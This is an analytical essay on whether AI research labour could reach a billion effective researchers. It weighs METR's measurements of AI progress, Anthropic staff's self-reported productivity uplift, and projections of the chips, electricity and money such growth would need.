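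The November update added open-ended work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, though, with METR rating the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

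If AI improves more slowly at choosing research directions than at coding, people will still be needed for part of the job, and research labour will grow more slowly than time horizons.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement. They gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them.

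Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human attempt on each task, so it could get the same result with about 43% of the compute. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate was steady, models matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

This measure is closer to research than a time horizon is, and it is relevant to the shortage of chips for experiments. Adding more AI researchers of the same quality may only lengthen the wait for chips, but researchers who choose experiments twice as well can learn twice as much from the chips a developer already has.

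It still isn't a measure of labour, which is the product of copies, speed and quality, because it covers only one part of quality. Converting it to labour would require knowing how many more people it takes to choose experiments 2.3 times as well as the best of a group of experts. The best attempt from a larger group would be better, but nobody knows by how much. The record also covers only ten months and eight tasks, each small enough for a recruited expert to finish. Research at a frontier developer includes programmes that run for months, where a bad early choice does much more damage.

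### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also looked for faster progress in Anthropic's internal data, which its team worked with for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews with staff and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself.

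The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

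The interval makes the result look more precise than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

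Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Adding the newer internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress just before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

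Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on non-public evidence.

#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

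AI could be responsible for most of the acceleration in October 2026 without having caused most of the year's extra progress. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in Mythos Preview, the model behind the jump, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant AI help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes this explanation but adds that Anthropic would not share details.

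Anthropic's staff disagree about the causes too. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

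An estimate of algorithmic progress would be especially useful for estimating research labour because it would exclude the effect of larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges this as a weakness.

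An earlier disagreement shows that the pace is hard to measure even with access to the data. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI, while the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

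Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing says only that it "may imminently meet" it. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

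#### From a faster pace to a doubling time

The assessment compares two periods, so it gives a single change in pace rather than a doubling time. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI had raised the pace to 1.2 times the historical rate by May 2026 and to 1.7 times by November. The pace would then have grown by a factor of 1.4, or half a doubling, in six months. Labour must have grown by more than that, because progress also depends on chips, but estimating how much more requires a model of how research works.

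### What staff say about their own productivity

Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a person gets done, is much closer to the quantity in the claim. The easiest way to measure it is to ask people. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that the figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

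Earlier answers were lower. The forum user wunan discusses an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) in which heavy AI users reported a median uplift of two and a mean of over three. In April 2026, staff reported an uplift of about four for Mythos. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it.

A rise in uplift from 4 to 12 in about six months means a doubling time of just under four months. The part that AI adds grew somewhat faster. A person with an uplift of 4 does their own work plus three times as much again, and an uplift of 12 adds eleven times as much. The added part therefore rose from 3 to 11, doubling every 3.2 months.

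These numbers come from different groups, who may have answered different questions. In the survey of heavy users, using the mean instead of the median changes the result by more than half a doubling.

#### Why self-reports may run high

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took about 20% longer with AI, and wunan cites the trial as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps their own work. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging the tools' effect.

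The question can also mislead respondents. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster. The same day's work now takes 54% of a day, so the researcher is less than twice as fast overall. Someone who thinks mainly of coding when answering the poll will still report a 12-fold speedup.

People also change which tasks they do, and some developers told METR that they now choose ones that suit AI. A researcher might use AI to run ten analyses in an afternoon that would once have taken two weeks. If only one of them was worth two days of the researcher's time, the gain is much smaller than two weeks' work.

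People who like the tools are also probably more willing to vote in an emoji poll about them, and their colleagues can see the vote. METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a more formal Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

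*My picture of the present in AI* gives far lower estimates, with engineering work sped up by a factor of 1.6 and overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. This is one outsider's guess, and it may be too low by now, since few people outside Anthropic expected what METR found. Cotra's tentative estimate of a tenfold uplift is close to the staff's own figure, but Cotra derives it from the pace of progress, using assumptions that could easily give half as much.

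#### What the code records imply

Anthropic reports, from records of code rather than anyone's impressions, that the eightfold increase in code merged per engineer came entirely between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is three doublings in about 16 months, or one every five and a half months.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the model Kwa uses, labour uplift grows with the square root of code output, so uplift takes twice as long to double, about 11 months. The polls and the code records cover different months, but their doubling times differ by a factor of nearly three, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

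### A randomised comparison of two models

A controlled trial would avoid most of the problems with self-reports, but the obvious design no longer works. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up, so the trial underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who had several agents working at once.

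METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants all had the same task, to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster, and each had eight hours of active working time.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the result doesn't depend on who likes AI or on how fast people feel they are working.

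What the pilot measures is the ratio between the uplifts from two models:

$$\frac{U_{\text{Fable 5}}}{U_{\text{Opus 4.6}}} \approx 1.8$$

On this task, the uplift from Fable 5 is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, but the comparison doesn't give either uplift on its own. If Opus 4.6 made people no faster than working without AI, the uplift from Fable 5 is 1.8. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, it is 5.4. An uplift of 12 from Fable 5 would require an uplift of almost seven from Opus 4.6.

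The pilot and the polls don't contradict each other, because the staff's figure of 12 is for a more capable internal model. Anthropic's staff reported a figure of four for Mythos, which was also stronger than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was worth at most four, Fable 5 would be worth at most about seven, and a later model could plausibly have reached 12. But this calculation starts from the staff's own figure of four, so it can't confirm that figure.

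Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June. An increase of 1.8 times in four months would mean a doubling time of just under five months, but two models are too few to define a trend. The task, making a program faster, also favours AI because it has a clear score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The speed-up over a whole research job, with its meetings, false starts and choices of direction, could be much smaller. The pilot measured people's active time, so it shows how much human effort a better model saved, which can differ from how much sooner the work was finished.

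### Extending the self-reports to 2028

Lifland and colleagues use self-reported uplift to forecast when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's whole human research team. They assume that uplift keeps growing exponentially and calculate that in mid-2028 it will reach the level they associate with such a system.

An example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose uplift is 12 in October 2026, doubles every six months, and must reach 100. That takes three doublings, and the date is April 2028. If it must reach 1,000, the date is the end of 2029. (These are invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

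Exaggeration in the answers doesn't change the estimated doubling time if it stays constant. If staff always report three times their true uplift, answers of 4 and 12 correspond to true values of about 1.3 and 4, which are still a factor of three apart. In the example with a level of 100, the date becomes about ten months later. But if people exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, part of the apparent growth is not real, and the estimated doubling time is too short.

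Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, because better AI researchers could speed up the improvement of the next ones. When they extrapolate from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, they get an earlier date, late 2027.

Even if the forecast is right, it only covers when AI will reach a certain level of ability, not how many effective researchers there will be. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed, so growth in chips and efficiency would matter much more than it does now.

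### Which measurements are of labour

| What doubles | Doubling time | Period covered | Share of 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task models can do, METR's 2025 estimate | 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 25% |
| Length of task models can do, since then | about 4 months (METR's trend: 3.6) | March 2025 to November 2026 | 7% |
| Efficiency with experiment compute, *TasteVal* | 3 months | December 2025 to October 2026 | 3% |
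| Code merged per engineer, Anthropic | 5.5 months | January 2025 to spring 2026 | 6% |
| Self-reported labour uplift, Anthropic | just under 4 months | April to October 2026 | 2% |
| Labour uplift on one task, METR's pilot | just under 5 months | February to June 2026 | 1% |

None of these series measures the number of effective researchers. The last two rows come closest, since multiplying labour uplift by the number of staff gives a company's effective research labour. The polls cover people's whole jobs but measure uplift badly, while the pilot measures it well but only for one task and one pair of models.

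The poll results rose from 4 to 12, which is 1.6 doublings. Going from 10,000 effective researchers to a billion takes 16.6 doublings. Time horizons have a much longer record, with more than 15 doublings since 2019. But their doubling time has roughly halved over that period, and nobody knows how to convert time horizons into labour.

METR could build a better series by repeating its pilot whenever a new model comes out. If people work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, and 1.5 times as fast with its successor as with Fable 5, then they work 2.7 times as fast with the successor as with Opus 4.6. No participant would have to work without AI. The task would have to change occasionally, because once a model can do it alone, there is no human working time to compare. A few years of such results would give a measured doubling time for labour uplift, although agents that work without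 a human researcher would still need a separate count.

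## The chips, electricity and money a billion AI researchers would need

The fifth premise of the argument is that hardware can support the growth. If each AI researcher needs one H100-equivalent running continuously, a billion researchers would need a billion H100-equivalents, about 25 times the stock that the earlier projection gives for the end of 2026. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 0.7 terawatts, or about 6,100 terawatt-hours a year. That is about six times the 1,000 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

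Chips draw only about half of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Servers, networking and cooling use the rest. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs chips for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts of power for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, the billion researchers would need 1.6 terawatts, more than three times the average output of all US power stations in 2023. That is 14,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly half of the roughly 30,000 that Shiller gives for the whole world.

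Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a billion H100-equivalents would cost $50 trillion, close to half of the world's annual economic output.

Newer chips reduce both figures. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post on the growth of AI computing, estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell hardware costs about $55,000 a chip, including everything around it. Each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, so an H100-equivalent costs $22,000 and a billion of them cost $22 trillion. By the specifications Shiller lists, a Blackwell B200 needs about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, or 890 with the usual doubling for the rest of the building.

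### How software changes the bill

One H100-equivalent each is a fairly generous allowance. A chip that runs all day for a researcher who works eight hours supplies three H100-hours for every hour of work. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 was 0.2, while OpenAI's own research agents seemed to use nearly ten in August 2026. Here is the bill at that allowance, and with 10 and 100 times less compute per researcher:

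| H100-equivalents per researcher | Chips needed, in H100-equivalents | Electricity per year, chips only | Electricity per year, whole site | Purchase cost at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 6,100 TWh | 14,000 TWh | $50 trillion |
| 0.1 | 100 million | 610 TWh | 1,400 TWh | $5 trillion |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 61 TWh | 140 TWh | $500 billion |

The five largest American developers probably already have more chips than the bottom row of the table requires. By Epoch AI's median estimate, a billion digital workers would need 68 million H100-equivalents, less than twice the world's stock. If each researcher instead used ten H100s around the clock, the chips alone would cost several times the world's yearly economic output.

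Better software lowers the bill without any new hardware. If running efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the bill moves down one row of the table every two years. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, each row takes two and a half years. A 2.5-fold gain on a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents adds as much capacity as buying another 60 million, which would cost $3 trillion at the New Carlisle price.

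But these gains are measured at a fixed level of model ability. Nobody knows how much compute the first model that can do nearly the whole job will need, and that amount can start to fall only once the model exists.

The table's figures also apply only if every chip runs AI researchers. If 4% of chips did, which is Dean's guess for a leading company in 2026, a billion researchers using one H100-equivalent each would require a total stock of 25 billion H100-equivalents.

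### What happens when spending stops rising

If sales of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would pass a billion H100-equivalents in 2030 and 25 billion at the end of 2033. By 2050 it would be about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$. Even if energy per operation kept falling at its historical rate, those chips would use more power than the Earth receives from sunlight, so the growth has to slow well before then.

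Nesov's post, which concerns the largest systems for training a single model, makes the clearest argument for an early and severe slowdown. In 2022 the system for GPT-4 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The site OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, with about 160 times the computing power. Computing power would therefore grow 3.55-fold a year.

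Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. The computing a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest comes from higher spending. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. If the trend continues, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thinks spending probably can't reach the 2030 figure unless AI has become far more capable by then.

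Once spending stops rising, computing power can grow only as fast as its price falls:

$$3.55\text{-fold a year} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.4\text{-fold a year}$$

Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower pace of 1.4-fold a year after that, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until about 2050.

#### Objections to the slowdown

One problem raised in the discussion below the post is that the price of a chip includes a large profit for Nvidia, so competition could make computing much cheaper without any technical progress. Epoch AI's data on chip purchases provide some evidence for this. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave nearly six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Google pays a supplier for its TPUs instead of paying Nvidia's margin. (The comparison covers the chips alone, without servers or buildings.) Nesov replies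 that competition can remove the margin only once. Even if that cut the cost of a whole system by 60%, it would save less than three of the 22 years.

Another commenter, starting from factory output, calculates that if chip output grows 1.3-fold and each unit of chip area gets 1.2 times as fast each year, computing power grows about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov reaches the same rate by assuming that budgets rise a little. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth in AI budgets would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

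A third objection is that the slowdown could be worse, because chip designers pay for research out of sales. If sales stop growing, the chips themselves might nearly stop improving too. Nesov accepts that this would slow growth further, but still bases the forecast on the 1.4-fold trend because it has lasted for decades, even as the techniques behind it changed. I find no better basis for a forecast in the exchange, but research budgets were rising while the trend held, and it may not continue if they stay flat.

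The whole argument also applies only to a world in which AI has no transformative commercial success, and Nesov doesn't particularly expect that world. AI systems good enough to count as a billion researchers would very likely succeed commercially, so spending might well start rising again when they arrived.

#### The stock of chips in 2050

Nesov's argument is about one company's training system, but the same reasoning applies to the world's yearly output of chips. Suppose output grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028, when it reaches 156 million H100-equivalents, and then more slowly. If chips last six years, the stock develops like this:

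| Yearly growth in chip output after 2028 | Stock reaches 1 billion | Stock reaches 25 billion | Stock at the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2030 | 2033 | $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 1.55-fold | 2031 | 2038 | 6 trillion |
| 1.4-fold | 2031 | 2040 | 800 billion |
| 1.2-fold | 2032 | 2049 | 34 billion |
| none | never (levels off at 940 million) | never | 940 million |

Under Nesov's slowdown, 4% of the chip stock would be enough by 2040 to run a billion researchers at one H100-equivalent each. That is about seven years later than in the fastest row. Only a much harsher slowdown, close to the bottom of the table, would leave too few chips for a billion researchers.

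Falling hardware prices would make the biggest difference to the cost. An H100-equivalent cost $22,000 in 2026. If that price falls 1.4-fold a year, it will be about $200 by 2040, and a billion of them will cost $200 billion. If it falls 1.2-fold a year, a billion will cost $1.7 trillion. The $50 trillion figure is based on hardware like that at New Carlisle, and nobody would buy it all at once.

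Shiller projects chip supply separately, with five scenarios in which growth levels off before 2050. Shiller counts operations per second, which convert to H100-equivalents at about $10^{15}$ each:

| Shiller's scenario | Main assumptions | Stock in 2050, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | No better chips and no more of them per year than in 2025 | 100 million |
| Rather conservative | Computing per dollar doubles twice, production capacity triples | 2 billion |
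| Moderate | Four doublings, 10 times the capacity | 33 billion |
| Rather optimistic | Six doublings, 25 times the capacity | 400 billion |
| Highly optimistic | Nine doublings, 50 times the capacity | 3 trillion |

The world spends about $1 trillion a year on chips by 2032 in the moderate scenario and $5 trillion in the highly optimistic one. If 4% of the chip stock is used to run AI researchers, at one H100-equivalent each, the moderate scenario supports 1.3 billion of them. The rather conservative scenario supports only 80 million, though running them 12.5 times more efficiently would bring that to a billion.

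Recent growth has been faster than any of these scenarios assume. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 1.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, compared with 1.1 billion in the highly optimistic case. Limits on electricity may keep the stock within Shiller's range.

### What could stop the growth

#### Factories, packaging and memory

An AI chip starts as a logic die, a piece of silicon with circuits on it. The manufacturer then joins the die to stacks of very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than the supply of logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Manufacturers can expand packaging and memory production faster than they can build new chip factories.

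One commenter on Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI chip output could therefore grow quickly if TSMC switched lines from phone and laptop chips. After that, output could grow only as fast as companies build factories, and another commenter expected this limit to matter from around 2028.

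In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents might be available for one training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. That was after developers had divided the supply among themselves and set some aside for customers, so a total stock of several hundred million by 2030 seemed feasible even before the recent surge in orders.

#### Electricity and grid connections

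In the same analysis, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did. It thought US data centre capacity could grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with around 30 of the 90 for AI. That forecast now looks too cautious, because the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would already need about 30 gigawatts if all of them were running, though perhaps only 16 million were.

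But the trend in chip sales is hard to reconcile with the International Energy Agency's projection. At 2.5-fold growth, there would be 1.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. If the power each one needs falls by a factor of 1.28 a year from Blackwell's 890 watts, it will be about 330 watts by then, and together they would use some 4,700 terawatt-hours a year at full power. That is nearly five times the agency's figure for all the world's data centres combined. Data centres usually draw well below their rated power, which might reduce the gap to a factor of three.

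The electricity the agency projects would power far fewer chips. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, and AI accounts for three quarters of the projected increase. That share is enough to run about 130 million more H100-equivalents at 330 watts each. Either electricity supply will grow much faster than governments' current policies imply, or chip sales will slow before 2030, and probably some of both will happen. The agency blames slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, and notes that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support.

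Epoch AI thought that a company willing to pay could arrange large new gas or solar supplies within three to five years. The most recent American power stations above three gigawatts took about five years to build, and a billion researchers on New Carlisle's hardware would need more than 500 stations of that size. A five-year wait matters a great deal to a forecast of a billion researchers by 2031, but little to one for 2050.

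Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. If the two records are comparable, computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year, somewhat faster than the 1.28-fold a year that Epoch AI measured for chips between 2010 and 2024.

#### Investment and revenue

According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. By the third quarter, capital spending by the five companies that own most of the data centres was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or run down their savings. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

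Lenders will want to see revenue. Nesov estimates that an AI industry which stays mildly useful to everyone might bring its most successful companies around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants earn, while AI that can do people's jobs could draw on tens of trillions of dollars in wages. Anthropic has moved quickly towards $100 billion. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, but also a drop in quarterly growth from 144% to 47%.

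Assume each AI researcher runs on one H100-equivalent that costs $50,000 and lasts six years, and that electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, Shiller's round figure. Each researcher then costs about $11,000 a year, including $2,800 for electricity. A billion would cost $11 trillion a year, around a tenth of gross world product. If each needed only a tenth as much compute, the total would be $1.1 trillion a year, about what the world already invests in AI. That amount is large but not absurd if the research pays for itself.

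Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, sustaining their recent fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending that starts at $1 trillion could grow this fast only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

#### Energy per operation

Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum on the energy used in computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits (an illustrative number), the H100 uses about 120,000 times the minimum energy.

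Chips would take 47 years to close that gap if their energy efficiency improved 1.28-fold a year, and about 35 years at 1.4-fold. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, they would reach the absolute limit after 2050 at either rate. Ordinary silicon will probably stop improving much earlier, because moving data along wires and switching transistors reliably take far more energy than erasing a bit.

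The larger projections would fall most if chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient early. Under Nesov's slowdown, the 800 billion H100-equivalents of 2050 would use about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year if efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year. At 1.28-fold, they would use 26,000, close to what the world generates now. If efficiency stopped improving after one more tenfold gain, they would need over 20 times today's world supply, and most of them would never be built.

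A billion researchers would use much less electricity, about 780 terawatt-hours a year at one H100-equivalent each after the same tenfold gain. Far better efficiency is possible, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. A billion brains use about 20 gigawatts, a thirty-fifth of what a billion H100s draw.

### The decade after AI matches human researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two scenarios for the ten years after AI's research effort equals that of all human researchers. In the conservative one, power shortages have already ended the growth of training runs, and AI does not speed up its own software progress. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, or about 10,000 times over the decade. The compute for running models doubles each year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade. Together, these gains increase AI research effort about fivefold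 a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade.

In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches that point soon, while training runs can still grow 1,000-fold, and it speeds up its own software progress. Algorithmic efficiency improves ten-million-fold and the compute for running models grows 10,000-fold. Research effort rises by a factor of about $10^{14}$ over the decade, or 25-fold a year. A separate estimate, which starts from 2025 rather than the moment of equality, gives an increase of up to $10^{17}$-fold if AI accelerates software progress and $10^{11}$-fold if it doesn't.

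The conservative scenario uses cautious assumptions for training but not for hardware. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, doubling the compute for running models every year requires spending to grow 1.43-fold a year. After ten years, spending would be 35 times today's level, or $35 trillion a year. The aggressive scenario would need roughly $330 trillion, about three times current world output. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to set off an industrial explosion, which might pay for this, but the hardware forecast would then depend on a second, larger claim about the economy.

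A billion effective researchers would require none of that new hardware. In the conservative scenario, better algorithms alone raise the number from 12 million to a billion in just under five years if running efficiency improves one-for-one with training efficiency, or in nearly ten years if it improves only with the square root of training efficiency. If chip production stopped growing once there were 12 million, the billion would therefore arrive several years later, but it would still arrive as long as software kept improving.

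### Limits that people choose

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

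A town can keep a data centre out, but the developer can usually build it elsewhere, later and at a higher cost. Local votes would limit the total built only if most places with spare power also refused. That is plausible for a project on the scale of the top row of the first table, which would need the equivalent of about 1,500 New Carlisles.

Developers can also slow themselves down. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, and their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

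Even if the whole field had stopped for those six weeks, the number of AI researchers would reach a billion just six weeks later than otherwise and then grow as before. Limiting the growth rate has a much larger effect because the effect builds up every year. If governments agreed in 2028 to hold chip output at that year's level, the stock would never reach a billion H100-equivalents, whereas under Nesov's slowdown it would be 800 billion by 2050. No such agreement is close, and better software would still multiply the work the capped stock could do.

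### When demand runs out before chips do

Shiller's forecast of digital minds is based on both the chips that could run them and the uses people might have for them. The abstract forecasts hundreds of millions by 2050, while the full text says there could be billions. The demand-based estimate for 2050 has a median of 1.34 billion and a mean of 12 billion, which is higher because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers.

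In the moderate chip scenario, just 0.01% of the world's computing power could run about 2.3 billion minds in 2050, so Shiller thinks that interest, comfort and need will limit the number before hardware does. People have time for only so many virtual friends, however cheap they are. Some people will not want any, and companies may make their products less human-like to avoid controversy.

The number of digital minds that the chips could run depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Shiller's figure of 2.3 billion assumes that each needs no more than Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If each needs as much as a human brain, which Shiller takes to be $10^{15}$ operations a second, the same 0.01% of chips could run only about 3 million. That is one H100-equivalent per mind, so a billion researchers would take about 3% of the chips in the moderate scenario, 300 times the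 share that Shiller assumes for digital minds.

A digital mind is also a very different unit from an effective researcher, because Shiller counts each individual that fills a role, however little it does. A virtual friend is active for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher is active for ten subjective years per calendar year, about 280 times as much. One such researcher works as many hours as 44 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. A few tens of millions of them could therefore match the output of a billion human researchers, if their work were as good and they didn't duplicate one another's.

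Demand is less limited for research than for friendship. Shiller suggests that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could use almost unlimited computing. But at the New Carlisle price, a developer will add another AI researcher only if it expects the extra research to be worth more than $11,000 a year.

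## How much progress extra research labour buys

What one more AI researcher is worth to a developer depends on what else the research needs. Improving AI software takes both labour and experiment compute. Economists describe how such inputs combine with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of input into an amount of output. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this one:

$$\text{pace of software progress} = (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

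Each quantity is a multiple of its present value. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone makes progress only 46% faster. For a thousandfold rise in labour with no extra compute,

$$1000^{0.55} \approx 45$$

so software would improve about 45 times as fast, at least until ideas got harder to find.

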